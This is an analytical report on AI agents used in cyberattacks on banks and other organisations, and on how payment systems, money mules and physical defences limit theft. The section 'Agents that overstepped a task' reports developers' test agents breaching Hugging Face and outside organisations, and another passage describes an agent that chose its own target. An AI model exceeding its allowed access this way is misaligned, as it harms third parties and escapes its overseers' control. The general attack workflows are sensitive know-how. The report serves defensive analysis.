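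One operator using AI breached nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and took more than 150 gigabytes of data. This case is better evidence than GTG-1002 of who besides a state could now do this, because a state can afford a team of hackers with or without AI.

### ARTEX

By the autumn of 2026, attackers no longer had to build the surrounding software themselves. In July, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, an open-source tool for authorised security testing. The FBI warned on 13 November that various attackers had been misusing it since at least August (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*).

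An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. As Shivam explains in *ARTEX explained*, the tool splits the objective into smaller tasks, assigns them to several AI agents, and uses the results of each step to choose the next. The operator can watch on a dashboard and intervene. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to whichever one the operator selects.

The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The estimates of attack costs left open whether attacks with cheap models would work. Some evidently do, at least against the systems ARTEX is best at attacking, such as supplier portals, old services and staff sales tools that get less attention than a company's main applications.

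Some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI didn't publish how often this happened. Privileged access to one cloud service or server may not extend to the rest of a company's systems, so ARTEX may not have controlled the whole company by that point.

The most damaging known use of AI against a real network was an attack on ConnectWise, an American company that supplies software to IT service providers. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a Chinese state group. The attackers obtained the credentials of ConnectWise's cloud backup application, which customers had authorised to access their Microsoft accounts. They then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' environments, making 2,900 attempts a minute according to *Microsoft*, an Infosecurity Magazine article on Microsoft's findings.

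News reports differ on whether the attackers got into those 2,250 environments. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to them, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, covering the same FBI notice, described attempted sign-ins. Microsoft clarified that the figure counted attempted sign-ins, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, or about 7% of the total.

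iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists that count along with other cases, and together they show how much the number of targets can exceed the number of confirmed victims.

| Use of ARTEX | Organisations targeted or attacked | Confirmed result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storm-0940, through ConnectWise | More than 2,250 | At least 162 compromised |
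| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200, in 14 countries | At least 9 compromised |
| A South Korean gang, seven of whose suspected members police arrested | More than 90 | About 8.2 million records stolen |

A success rate of 5% or 7% would be poor for a human team working on one target at a time, but it is only a small drawback for an automated attacker that can work on many at once.

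The ConnectWise case is also the best public evidence on lasting control. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, but that at many organisations the group gained privileged access that could outlast a clean-up. The group changed application credentials and permissions, so resetting the stolen credentials would not necessarily end its access. Experienced human hackers, whom Microsoft has tracked as a group since 2021, planned the attack and used AI to speed it up.

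ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and found the unauthorised access two days later. It took several cloud services offline and, on 22 October, began restoring the backup service in stages. The stored backups stayed encrypted and isolated, and the company found no sign that the intruders had compromised them.

The FBI advised organisations to list every application that faces the internet, keep cloud administration interfaces off the open internet, limit what each application may do, cap the rate of requests, and search for exposed passwords and keys. None of this advice was specific to AI. Limits on application permissions would have mattered most to ConnectWise's customers, who were exposed through access they themselves had granted. ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, so its users tend to set off alarms, but it is difficult to respond before they finish.

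Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version continued to circulate. In November, Check Point Research found 1,608 ARTEX dashboards open to the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count omits any dashboards that attackers hid.

### One instruction, or none

In a few cases people seem to have done much less. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a campaign that Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed in July 2026. The operator sent a single instruction through a messaging app. The agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, then compared software products by how serious their flaws were and how many people used them, and picked its own target.

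Researchers know this in such detail because the agent mistakenly published its own working files on the internet. A more careful agent or person would have left much less to analyse, so the public record probably over-represents clumsy attacks.

Cyber Florida's *Florida Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Intelligence* describes a recent, unnamed campaign in which AI agents found targets and attempted exploits on their own, but a person still had to direct the confirmed data theft by hand.

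The security company Sysdig claims to have found a ransomware attack (one that demands payment for restoring data or systems) in which an AI model carried out every stage without a human operator. According to OODA Loop's *JadePuffer*, which summarises Sysdig's account, the model entered through a known vulnerability in an internet-facing tool for building AI applications, then reached a production database server.

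If Sysdig is right, an AI has already carried out a criminal attack from entry to extortion. But outside investigators see mainly what happened on the victim's machines, which makes it hard to prove that nobody was supervising the AI. Somebody presumably set up the agent and expected to collect the money. Sysdig also sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from announcing the first one. The claim may still be true, but independent confirmation would make it more convincing. The entry point was routine, and patching the tool or taking it off the internet would have closed it.

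### Agents that overstepped a task

The evidence that AI was responsible is better when a developer reports on its own agents, because the developer ran them and can check what they did. In two such cases, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and agents in misconfigured Anthropic tests breached three outside organisations. Nobody had deployed these agents to attack the victims, so the motives that usually help a bank guess who might target it, such as theft or espionage, did not apply.

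CERT-In's October advisory covered test agents that entered Indian organisations' systems and attacks in which criminals deliberately used open-source agents. According to a government official cited in Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers*, the incidents came to light when OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed them. The affected organisations couldn't detect the access on their own.

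This is worrying because an agent that oversteps a task has no obvious reason to be especially stealthy. If a victim misses an intruder like that, it may well miss one that is trying to hide. It also means the number of known cases depends on how willing developers are to look for such incidents and admit to them. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents, or a company that runs an open-weight model in its own tests, may never find out that an incident happened.

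### Stolen records at South Korean banks

The attacks on South Korea's financial firms came to light on 30 September 2026, when Shinhan Bank discovered a breach. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls them the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026).

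*AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the attackers avoided the banks' core networks and probed systems that employees, outside contractors and loan agents use. The attackers took names, contact details, resident registration numbers, incomes and loan limits, but regulators found no evidence that they took account or card numbers. Nothing published suggests that they could change a balance or release a payment.

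A fraudster who knows the details of someone's loan application can convincingly pose as the bank, but stealing money that way would depend on deceiving the customer.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* reports that Shinhan took 15 hours and 26 minutes to detect its breach, Hana Bank nearly 42 hours and KB Kookmin Bank nearly 68. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network lasted about as long as Shinhan's delay. The Korean figures somewhat weaken the objection that a real security team would have interrupted such a run, but the banks presumably watch their core systems more closely than a sales tool.

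Two other large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected and blocked attempted intrusions, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130. Common ones included missing patches, software that its maker no longer supported, no round-the-clock monitoring, and weak login checks on external systems. Regulators also criticised firms for keeping too much data and letting too many people see it. Fixing any of these problems would help against attackers, whether or not they use AI.

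Investigators found traces of ARTEX on a server that they believe the attackers used, and the same internet address turned up at all seven of the firms first affected. At that stage the head of the Financial Services Commission said only that he couldn't rule out that AI was involved. In October the security company CrowdStrike concluded that the suspect had used ARTEX with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It had moderate confidence that he was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, partly because of Chinese-language prompts.

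Prompts are much better evidence of AI's involvement than the speed or style of an attack, which is sometimes all investigators have. But the published evidence doesn't show how much the agents decided for themselves. Reused passwords from earlier leaks probably also played a part, and criminals were automating login attempts with such passwords long before they had AI agents.

### Unauthorised payments in India

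It is easy to confuse AI agents getting into individual customers' accounts with an attack on the bank itself. The security start-up Straiker reported that a gang called CyberCartel had used AI agents against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America and had entered some people's bank accounts. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* says that passwords and details were stolen from all of those institutions. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* more carefully notes that 400 is the number of targets and that nobody has independently verified the findings across them.

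US banks have detected unvetted AI agents in customers' accounts (Hale, 2026). An agent logged in as a customer can do whatever that customer can do, which may be enough to empty the account, but it has no control over other customers' accounts or the bank's ledger.

The Indian attackers got closer to the bank's own systems. India's cybercrime centre, I4C, and CERT-In described them in an advisory on 3 November. The attackers entered through unpatched software or misconfigured servers, then targeted the automated systems that pay out funds. They sent the money to accounts that criminals controlled at several banks, moved or withdrew it quickly, and deleted records to hinder investigators. Individual cases involved several crores (a crore is ten million rupees, or roughly $100,000), according to India TV's *AI-driven cyberattacks could put banks at risk of multi-crore fraud*.

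CERT-In said AI agents had cut the time between entry and final impact from days to a few hours. Attackers sometimes struck at weekends and on holidays, when fewer people were watching. The agency named Crafty Falcon as the group behind the campaign and listed ARTEX among the group's tools.

The mid-November advisory described a different method, in which attackers altered business records and approvals. The Hacker News reports that they abused business applications instead of directly exploiting the payment interfaces. The victims included technology companies that handle government-linked payments and payouts to suppliers, so some of the money may never have been in a bank's own systems. Patching and separating test systems from live ones would have obstructed the first method, but guarding against the second requires someone to check changes to payees and approvals independently. Limits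 on each transaction and each day's total would have reduced the losses from both.

These advisories come closest to confirming an AI-led intrusion into a bank's payment systems. They are stronger evidence than a vendor's announcement because they come from government agencies with access to the victims, and they confirm that money was transferred. But they describe the attacks as AI-assisted and don't estimate how much people directed them. CERT-In's analysis of Crafty Falcon drew on incidents at non-bank lenders, fintech companies, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges. The later advisory mentions "banking and financial services entities" but doesn't name any.

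Other bank breaches shouldn't be added to the count just because they happened at the same time. Khaleej Times discussed the December attack on BRED Banque Populaire in an article about AI, but gave no evidence that the attackers used AI.

A successful AI-led attack on a ledger could also have gone unreported. Banks must report intrusions to regulators much more often than to the public. India's six-hour reporting rule, for example, doesn't produce a public list of victims. The lack of a public case is therefore modest evidence that such attacks are rare, but poor evidence that none has happened. In India, where the payments are confirmed, the mid-November advisory describes attackers who sent false instructions through legitimate payment systems. Press accounts of the early-November advisories don't make clear whether those attackers controlled the payout systems or only misused them.

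## Would control of a bank's computers give control of its money?

Control of a bank's computers lets an intruder order payments, but whether the intruder keeps any money depends largely on institutions outside the bank. The best-documented example is the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank. The intruders sent genuine payment orders in the central bank's name for about $951 million and got away with about $81 million. The other orders failed at the New York Fed, which held the account, or at banks further along the route.

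### Thirty-five orders

The intruders prepared for more than a year. According to a criminal complaint that the US Department of Justice made public in 2018, they were researching Bangladeshi banks by October 2014. In January 2015 they emailed Bangladesh Bank's staff, posing as a job applicant. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the malicious file from those emails. The intruders later reached the machines that staff used to send Swift messages.

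ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* describes a poorly defended target, with four computers and four servers connected to Swift, no firewall and nobody monitoring them. Given AISI's test results, a frontier AI agent could probably break into such a network today. But the intruders also needed somewhere to send the money. In May 2015, nine months before the theft, someone opened accounts for them under false names at a Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC). The BBC's *The Lazarus heist* suggests that the group, which it links to North Korea, waited so long inside the bank's systems because it was still arranging how to get the money out.

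On Thursday 4 February 2016, as the weekend began in Bangladesh, the intruders sent the New York Fed 35 orders to pay from Bangladesh Bank's dollar account. The New York Fed said Swift had "fully authenticated" the orders, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016). No order failed for looking like a forgery.

All 35 payment requests failed at first because they did not name the correspondent banks, the intermediaries that would pass the money on. The intruders corrected the format and resent them. The Daily Star's *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*, a reprinted Reuters investigation, reports that the Fed's system then paid five automatically.

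| Orders | Amount | Where they ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 of the 35 resent | About $850 million | The New York Fed held them for review and never paid |
| 1 to Sri Lanka | $20 million | The Fed paid, but banks on the route queried a misspelling and the money came back |
| 4 to the Philippines | $81 million | The Fed paid, and accomplices emptied the accounts |

The reported amounts are consistent. Financial Advisor reports that $101 million was sent and $850 million was halted, and the four Philippine payments were for $6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million. Dark Reading (2016) counts only four payments as approved and lists the misspelled one as rejected, which suggests that the Fed caught the error. According to both the Justice Department's complaint and the more detailed Reuters account, that money left New York and a bank further along stopped it.

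The Fed stopped most of the money partly by luck. Bangladesh Bank normally sent it fewer than two payment instructions per working day, and none in the previous eight months had been for an individual. The thieves sent 35, mostly for individuals, but the Fed usually looked for odd patterns a day after paying. The word "Jupiter" in a Philippine bank's address alarmed its staff most, because a shipping company of that name was under US sanctions. The four payments that got through also went to a branch on Jupiter Street, but the system had already released them by the time staff flagged others. The blocked $850 million is therefore poor evidence that the checks in place in 2016 would have stopped a luckier thief.

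### Four days in Manila

The $81 million could still be recovered when it arrived in the Philippines. According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, also from Reuters, someone withdrew $22.7 million on Friday afternoon, but the rest stayed in the accounts through Monday, a public holiday.

Late on Monday, Bangladesh Bank asked RCBC to freeze the accounts. RCBC told a Philippine Senate committee that the messages went unread for almost a day because they were wrongly formatted and not marked urgent. On Tuesday morning nearly $58 million left the accounts, which held $68,305 when RCBC froze them that evening. Most of the money went into casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not then cover.

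About 70% of the stolen money was still in accounts under false names when the victim asked for it back. If someone at RCBC had read the messages promptly, the thieves might have kept closer to $23 million.

Later recoveries have been small. Reuters reported $18 million recovered in 2016. In January 2026 Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*, citing Bangladeshi police, listed recoveries of $20 million from Sri Lanka, $68,000 through RCBC and about $14 million by other means. The Sri Lankan money was never part of the $81 million, so by the police figures about $67 million is still missing. The two counts may differ because some money seized in the Philippines never reached Bangladesh, but neither report explains the difference.

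Two court decisions recovered less than they seem to have. In February 2024 a New York appeal court let Bangladesh Bank continue its lawsuit against RCBC, according to The Business Standard's *NY Supreme Court rules in favour of BB in $81m theft case*, which relied on the bank's own press release. In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025). The thieves had emptied the accounts nine years earlier, so that order amounts to a claim on RCBC's own funds. The Dhaka court would need help from abroad to enforce it.

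### Why changing a balance is not enough

A bank balance is a record of what the bank owes a customer. Suppose an intruder with full control of a bank's ledger adds £10 million to his account there. The ledger now shows £10 million more owed to customers, but nobody has paid the bank anything, so there is no new asset to match. Staff who reconcile the ledger with other records should find the difference, often within a day. The intruder could invent a matching asset, such as a loan to a fictitious company, which would take longer to expose but still would not bring in any money.

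To spend the £10 million elsewhere, he needs the bank to make a real payment. A transfer to another British bank comes out of the bank's own balance at the Bank of England, and he does not control that ledger. He could also try to withdraw the money from cash machines, but someone has to stand in front of each one, and each holds a limited amount.

Bangladesh Bank was in a similar position. Its dollars were an entry in the New York Fed's books, and the intruders could only ask the Fed to change that entry. But they could keep Bangladesh Bank from noticing. The Justice Department describes malware that interfered with the printed or electronic confirmations of Swift messages and with the database that stored them. One morning a printer that normally recorded transactions stopped working. This gave the thieves a weekend, but the New York Fed still had a record of each payment, and so did the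 banks that received the money.

A payment becomes harder to undo as it moves through the banking system. Before settlement, the sending bank or an intermediary can hold or cancel it. After settlement, the payment is final, so the sender can no longer take the money back on its own. The receiving bank can still freeze the account or return the money in a new payment, as happened in Sri Lanka. The money is practically beyond recall only once someone has turned it into cash, casino chips or something else that no bank can freeze.

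### Do receiving accounts limit bank theft?

A bank payment has to go to an account in somebody's name. Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that these accounts, not stolen passwords, limit how much thieves can take. They were writing about password theft from American consumers, but much of their reasoning applies to anyone who can order a false payment.

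Florêncio and Herley start from a US rule, Regulation E, that limits a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50. Most banks go further and refund everything. If anyone with a password could easily make a transfer that nobody could trace or reverse, a dishonest customer could send her own money to an account she secretly controlled, claim that a thief had done it, and collect a refund. Banks couldn't offer refunds to millions of people if this worked. Florêncio and Herley conclude that password-only transfers must generally be reversible, or at least traceable enough to expose a dishonest customer.

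A thief with a stolen password can transfer money out of an account, but the bank can reverse the transfer. To keep the money, he needs a money mule, who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form that no bank can recall. Many mules believe they have a real job processing payments. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the victim complains, the bank refunds her and reverses the $9,000 transfer. The mule now owes the $8,100 he wired away, so the thief has in effect stolen from him.

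Mules seem to be much scarcer than passwords. Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate from Cisco, the network equipment company, that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. The journalist Brian Krebs, who interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer, worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang. Researchers watching one network of infected computers saw it collect 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year.

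Criminals also offered stolen credentials at 5% or less of the money in the accounts. This is only weak evidence that emptying an account was the more valuable part of the work. Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that nobody had observed a completed sale on these markets, and that many of the sellers were probably cheating. If the passwords were fake, their low asking prices are little evidence of how hard it is to use a real one.

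Their evidence on reversals is firmer, though it comes from only five thefts from American organisations, all reported by Krebs. The thieves moved about $5 million in total, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it.

jabenninghoff (2012), in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, reports that Krebs disagreed with Florêncio and Herley about who loses. Krebs objected that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which Regulation E does not protect. Florêncio and Herley had considered these firms and thought the opportunity was modest, since thieves who successfully attacked 1% of America's 1.25 million small businesses each year and took $10,000 from each would make $125 million.

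But in the five cases they cite, the average unrecovered loss was about $206,000, roughly 20 times their assumption. That average is surely too high for a typical victim, because large thefts are more likely to make the news. The gap still shows how much the estimate depends on one mule moving no more than $10,000. Krebs's objection about who loses is a good one, but it doesn't make receiving accounts any easier to find.

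The Bangladesh theft supports the argument but also shows its limits. The intruders had the access they needed well before they had a way to move the money out. Yet the Fed stopped most of the $951 million, so the number of receiving accounts wasn't the immediate limit. The amount each account could receive mattered more, and one lax or corrupt branch can replace thousands of ordinary mules in an attack on a bank. Receiving $81 million in transfers of $10,000 would take 8,100 mules with one transfer each. The thieves used four accounts, because an RCBC branch accepted multimillion-dollar payments to people who did not exist.

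### Instant payments and cryptocurrency

We have assumed so far that a bank has time to notice a problem and act. Instant payment systems remove most of that time. They settle payments in seconds at any hour, including when staff are at home, and a thief can forward the money through several accounts before anyone complains.

C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian banks and payment firms to the central bank's systems, including Pix, the country's instant payment system. On 30 June 2025, thieves used C&M's connection to send false Pix transfers from accounts that its clients held at the central bank. One client, BMP, lost about R$541 million (roughly $100 million). São Paulo police arrested a C&M employee who they said had sold his login and further help for about R$15,000 (less than $3,000).

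The thieves moved more money than the Bangladesh intruders did, in hours instead of days, and without breaking into any of the banks. Instant payments left less time to catch the money, but the thieves still needed accounts to receive it. Police said a court had frozen R$270 million in one of those accounts, half as much as BMP had lost. The thieves converted part of the rest into cryptocurrency.

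Cryptocurrency comes closer to removing that need. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, which was about 18 times what the Bangladesh thieves got away with. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The thieves had tampered with an outside supplier's software, so that staff who thought they were approving a routine transfer handed over control of a wallet.

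No bank handled the transfer from Bybit to the thieves, so none could question it. Anyone can create an address to receive ether without giving a name, and no central operator can reverse a confirmed transfer. The blockchain is public, so people could watch the money leave, but that did little to get it back. In April 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69% of the funds were still traceable and less than 4% were frozen.

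Florêncio and Herley's argument therefore fails for the theft itself when the stolen asset is cryptocurrency. Part of it still applies when the thief wants to buy something from a seller who accepts only ordinary money. He may then need an account at an exchange, which can check his identity and freeze his funds. But he can wait months and try many exchanges, whereas the accomplices in Manila had to finish before RCBC read its messages.

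Most banks hold little cryptocurrency compared with their deposits and loans. To turn a bank's money into cryptocurrency, a thief must first pay a seller through the banking system. A bank that looks after cryptocurrency for customers is more exposed, because an intruder who gains control of its wallets can skip that payment. For other banks, the danger is the method the Brazilian thieves used, an instant payment followed by a quick conversion to cryptocurrency.

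### Could AI make the getaway easier?

There is much less evidence that AI helps thieves move money than that it helps them break in. According to the public warnings about the Indian thefts, AI sped up the intrusions. The warnings don't show that AI also found the receiving accounts or recruited the people behind them, which criminals were doing long before they had AI agents.

Adrian and colleagues warn that criminals can use deepfakes and synthetic identities at large scale. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details into a person who doesn't exist. The warning is a judgement about what the technology allows, and they don't measure how many accounts criminals have opened with these methods or how many stayed open long enough to receive stolen money.

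Recruiting mules looks like the easiest part to automate, because it consists largely of writing to strangers, posing as an employer and answering their questions. An AI agent could hold thousands of these conversations at once, but it is less clear whether they would produce thousands of usable accounts. Moving $951 million in transfers of $10,000 would take about 95,000 transfers. Even if each mule handled five before a bank froze the account, the thieves would need about 19,000 mules. A recruitment campaign of that size would be hard to hide, and banks would see many little-used accounts suddenly receiving money and sending it away.

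Impersonation could reduce the number of people thieves need. Florêncio and Herley noted in 2011 that opening an American bank account generally required government identification and a visit to a branch with cameras. Many banks now open accounts remotely, using a photograph of a document and a short video of the applicant. A convincing deepfake could defeat a weak version of that check. This may be the most important way AI could change Florêncio and Herley's argument, because it would let thieves create receiving accounts without persuading anyone to help. Banks can respond by limiting how much a new account may receive or how soon its owner may send money on. Adrian and colleagues also expect AI to help banks spot fraud.

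AI agents might also make many tiny transfers in the hope that nobody notices. Florêncio and Herley considered a thief who tries to steal $10,000 in transfers of $10. If each transfer has a chance *p* of being detected, the chance that all 1,000 go unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^1000, which exceeds 50% only if *p* is below about 0.07%. If *p* is 1%, the thief would almost certainly fail.

Their calculation assumes that one detected transfer ends the scheme. That is reasonable if all the transfers come from one account, but an AI agent with access to a million accounts could take $10 once from each. Some customers would complain and others might not. But the thief would still have to collect the money. If the transfers all went to a few accounts, a handful of complaints would identify those accounts, and spreading the payments over many destinations would again require mules.

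An AI system would probably help least with converting stolen money faster. Ordinary programs can already split cryptocurrency and move it through many addresses. An AI agent might respond more flexibly when an exchange blocked a transfer, but the thieves in Manila had several days, and they needed a cooperative bank branch more than speed.

An AI acting for itself would face the same obstacles, and it would also need a person's help or a false identity to open a bank account, because it has no legal identity. But it might not need ordinary money, because some companies that rent out servers accept cryptocurrency. This has not been tested in any known theft.

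### Harm without a getaway

Florêncio and Herley think it is good news that hackers have turned from sport to profit, a view they call "somewhat provocative". Banks have centuries of experience with thieves, and getting in and out with money is much harder than "simply smashing things up". An intruder who wants to damage a bank does not need an account to receive stolen money.

Extortion is an intermediate case. The intruder locks the bank's systems or threatens to publish its data, and demands cryptocurrency. He still has to collect the payment, but the victim makes it deliberately and won't ask a bank to reverse it. The victim in effect does the mule's job, which helps explain why ransomware suits criminals who control a company's computers but have no way to move its money.

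Stopping a bank's payments can leave it owing far more than any ransom. In November 2023 ransomware hit the American securities business of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted its settlement of trades in US government bonds. The business reportedly owed another bank, BNY Mellon, $9 billion for a time, and ICBC had to supply it with money. An intruder can therefore prevent a bank from meeting obligations of that size on time without tampering with any payment. The $9 billion was a temporary debt, not a loss, so it isn't comparable with the $81 million stolen from Bangladesh Bank.

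Undetected changes to records could be worse, because a bank that doesn't trust its ledger cannot safely make payments even when all its machines work. There is also less evidence about this kind of attack. In Bangladesh the intruders hid a theft for a few days by falsifying what staff could see. Changes to a ledger that went unnoticed for that long could do lasting damage, because staff may find the mismatches quickly but still need a long time to establish which entries are right, especially if the backups contain the same errors.

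The worst outcome for a solvent bank would be a run. Banks lend out most of what customers deposit, so no bank can repay everyone at once. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. They were reacting to losses on the bank's bonds, not to a hack, and most of their deposits exceeded the limit of the government guarantee.

A cyberattack would have to create similar doubt about whether depositors would get their money back. Most outages don't, and customers usually wait for a broken app to be fixed. A long outage combined with false balances and a convincing rumour that the money is gone could be more dangerous. AI could write and spread the rumour as well as help with the intrusion. An outage also prevents some customers from withdrawing while it lasts, so any rush to withdraw may come when the bank reopens.

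The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, describes three cyberattack scenarios in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). In the mildest, criminals repeatedly attack smaller institutions for money. One bank fails, and customers of other small banks move their deposits to larger ones because they fear their own bank will be next. In the second, foreign intelligence services stay hidden inside large banks for long periods and steal information, while payments continue as normal. In the most severe, a state attacks payment and settlement systems and runs a disinformation campaign at the same time.

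The ESRB attaches no probability to any of these scenarios, and it notes that past cyber incidents have usually stayed within one institution. The scenarios explain how trust could be lost but aren't evidence that it will be. The same document also describes a less dramatic way AI could interrupt a bank's service. If attackers can build an exploit within hours of a patch appearing, banks must install patches with less testing, and a faulty patch alone can stop a critical system.

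For a large bank, prolonged disruption is probably a greater danger than theft. Thieves face obstacles at several other institutions, and even the Bangladesh intruders, who met unusually weak ones, kept less than a tenth of what they tried to steal. Disruption requires control only of systems the bank itself runs, and ICBC's case shows how quickly a bank can come to owe more than it can pay. This judgement rests on few cases and on regulators' reasoning, because no cyberattack is known to have brought down a large bank through theft or disruption. For a small bank or payment firm, theft may be the greater danger, since a single theft on the scale of BMP's could use up its capital before anyone lost confidence in it.

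## How does a break-in by software compare with a bank robbery?

Banks cannot make robbery impossible, but they have made it slow, risky and poorly paid, and few people now try it. Most of their methods have an equivalent in a computer network. However, a robber who fails may spend years in prison, while a failed remote attacker has usually lost only a little money and can try another bank the same day.

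### How a branch protects its cash

A branch has to let strangers in, so most of its defences limit what a robber can take and how long he can safely stay. Tellers keep little cash within reach. At some branches they have to leave the window to get it from a machine that caps each withdrawal. One Canadian bank cut robberies by 65% in two years with such machines, according to a police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Branches keep larger sums in time-delay safes, which staff can't open quickly even under threat.

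Other measures matter once the robber has the cash. Staff may hand over dye packs, which stain the notes, or bait money, notes whose serial numbers the bank has recorded. These measures often fail or play no part. According to the security company Pinkerton's report on FBI data for 2019 to 2023, the alarm went off in 73% of American bank robberies and robbers took bait money in 12%. Police identified 52% of the robbers. BankersOnline's *Bank Robbery* notes that dye packs and hidden trackers help police catch robbers but don't prevent robberies.

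Insurance covers some of the loss from a bank robbery. Insurers can also require better equipment, and American Security's *UL Rated Safes* mentions their requirements as one reason to buy a tested safe.

Germany's cash machines show how well a mixture of these measures can work. Criminals there blow the machines open, but they made almost 70% fewer such attacks in 2025 than in 2023, according to data from the insurer R+V reported in Deutschlandfunk's *Zahl gesprengter Geldautomaten sinkt deutlich* (2026). R+V credits fog machines, dye and reinforced concrete housings. The federal police also point to arrests of international gangs, so it is unclear how much each measure contributed.

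### What a robbery pays

The economists Barry Reilly, Neil Rickman and Robert Witt obtained confidential records of 364 British bank raids between 2005 and 2008. Their study, which Smith (2012) introduced for Forbes in *Robbing Banks Not a Good Career Choice, Scientists Say*, found that the average raid took £20,331, or about £12,707 per raider, with an average of 1.6 raiders. This average includes the third of raids that took nothing, so a successful raid took around £30,000. The University of Sussex's *Robbing banks does pay* (2012) wrongly gives £20,331 as the average for successful raids.

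The economists estimate that a robber has about a 20% chance of arrest per raid. At that rate, he has a 59% chance of being arrested by the end of his fourth raid.

Some British branches have metal screens that shoot up between staff and customers in about half a second. The study estimates that a screen cuts the chance of a successful raid by 32 percentage points. Giovanni Mastrobuoni, another economist, objected in Scientific American's *Moot Loot* that careful robbers scout branches first and avoid those with screens, leaving them to careless robbers. If so, part of the apparent effect comes from the robbers' carelessness.

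Only 12% of the raided branches had screens, and the economists thought the screens weren't worth the money. About 1% of branches were raided in 2007, so the average branch lost roughly £205 a year. A £4,500 screen would take about 22 years to pay for itself even if it prevented every loss. This calculation leaves out the harm to staff and customers, which worries banks more than the money.

American bank robbers took an average of $4,200 in 2019, down from more than $38,000 in the late 1960s at 2019 prices, according to The Conversation. The FBI counted 9,540 bank robberies in 1992 and 1,362 in 2023, the latest year in its published bank figures as of April 2026. Crime and Justice News' *Bank Robberies See Dramatic Decline Over Past Few Decades* reports that bank robberies fell by 83% over 20 years while all robberies fell by 50%, so a general decline in crime explains only part of the change.

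Denmark went from 221 bank robberies in 2000 to none in 2022. The country's banking association credited better security and a shift away from cash, according to Semafor's *Denmark had zero bank robberies for the first time ever in 2022*. There were none in 2023 either, but Danmarks Nationalbank, the central bank, put that year's digital payment fraud at about 627 million kroner (roughly $90 million). A country can therefore nearly eliminate bank robbery and still lose a great deal to payment fraud, though these figures don't show that robbers became fraudsters.

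### Safe ratings and the rule of time

Testers rate a safe by how many minutes it resists an attack with particular tools. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, has a standard for burglary-resistant safes with ten classes (UL, 2009). In the class names, TL stands for tools, TR for cutting torches and TX for explosives. The number gives the minutes, and "X6" means that the rating covers all six sides instead of only the door and front.

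A TL-30 door must hold for 30 minutes against hand tools, drills, cutting wheels and power saws, according to American Security's *What Level of Protection Is Right for You?*. The door fails if the testers open it or cut a hole of six square inches. The testers have the engineering drawings, and the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real attack would usually take longer. The test doesn't include torches, so the rating doesn't cover them.

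Thirty minutes is useful only if someone arrives within that time. Suppose burglars start on a vault door at time zero, and the door resists for *P* minutes. An alarm detects them after *D* minutes, and the police need another *R* minutes to arrive. The burglars get in at *P* and the police arrive at *D* + *R*, so the vault is safe if

*P* > *D* + *R*.

Winn Schwartau, an American security consultant, applied this rule to computers in *Time-based security explained* (1998). If the inequality fails, the burglars have *D* + *R* − *P* minutes inside. His example is a jewellery shop with an ordinary window, which he counts as no protection. The alarm takes one second to go off and the robbers expect the police two minutes later, so they have 121 seconds.

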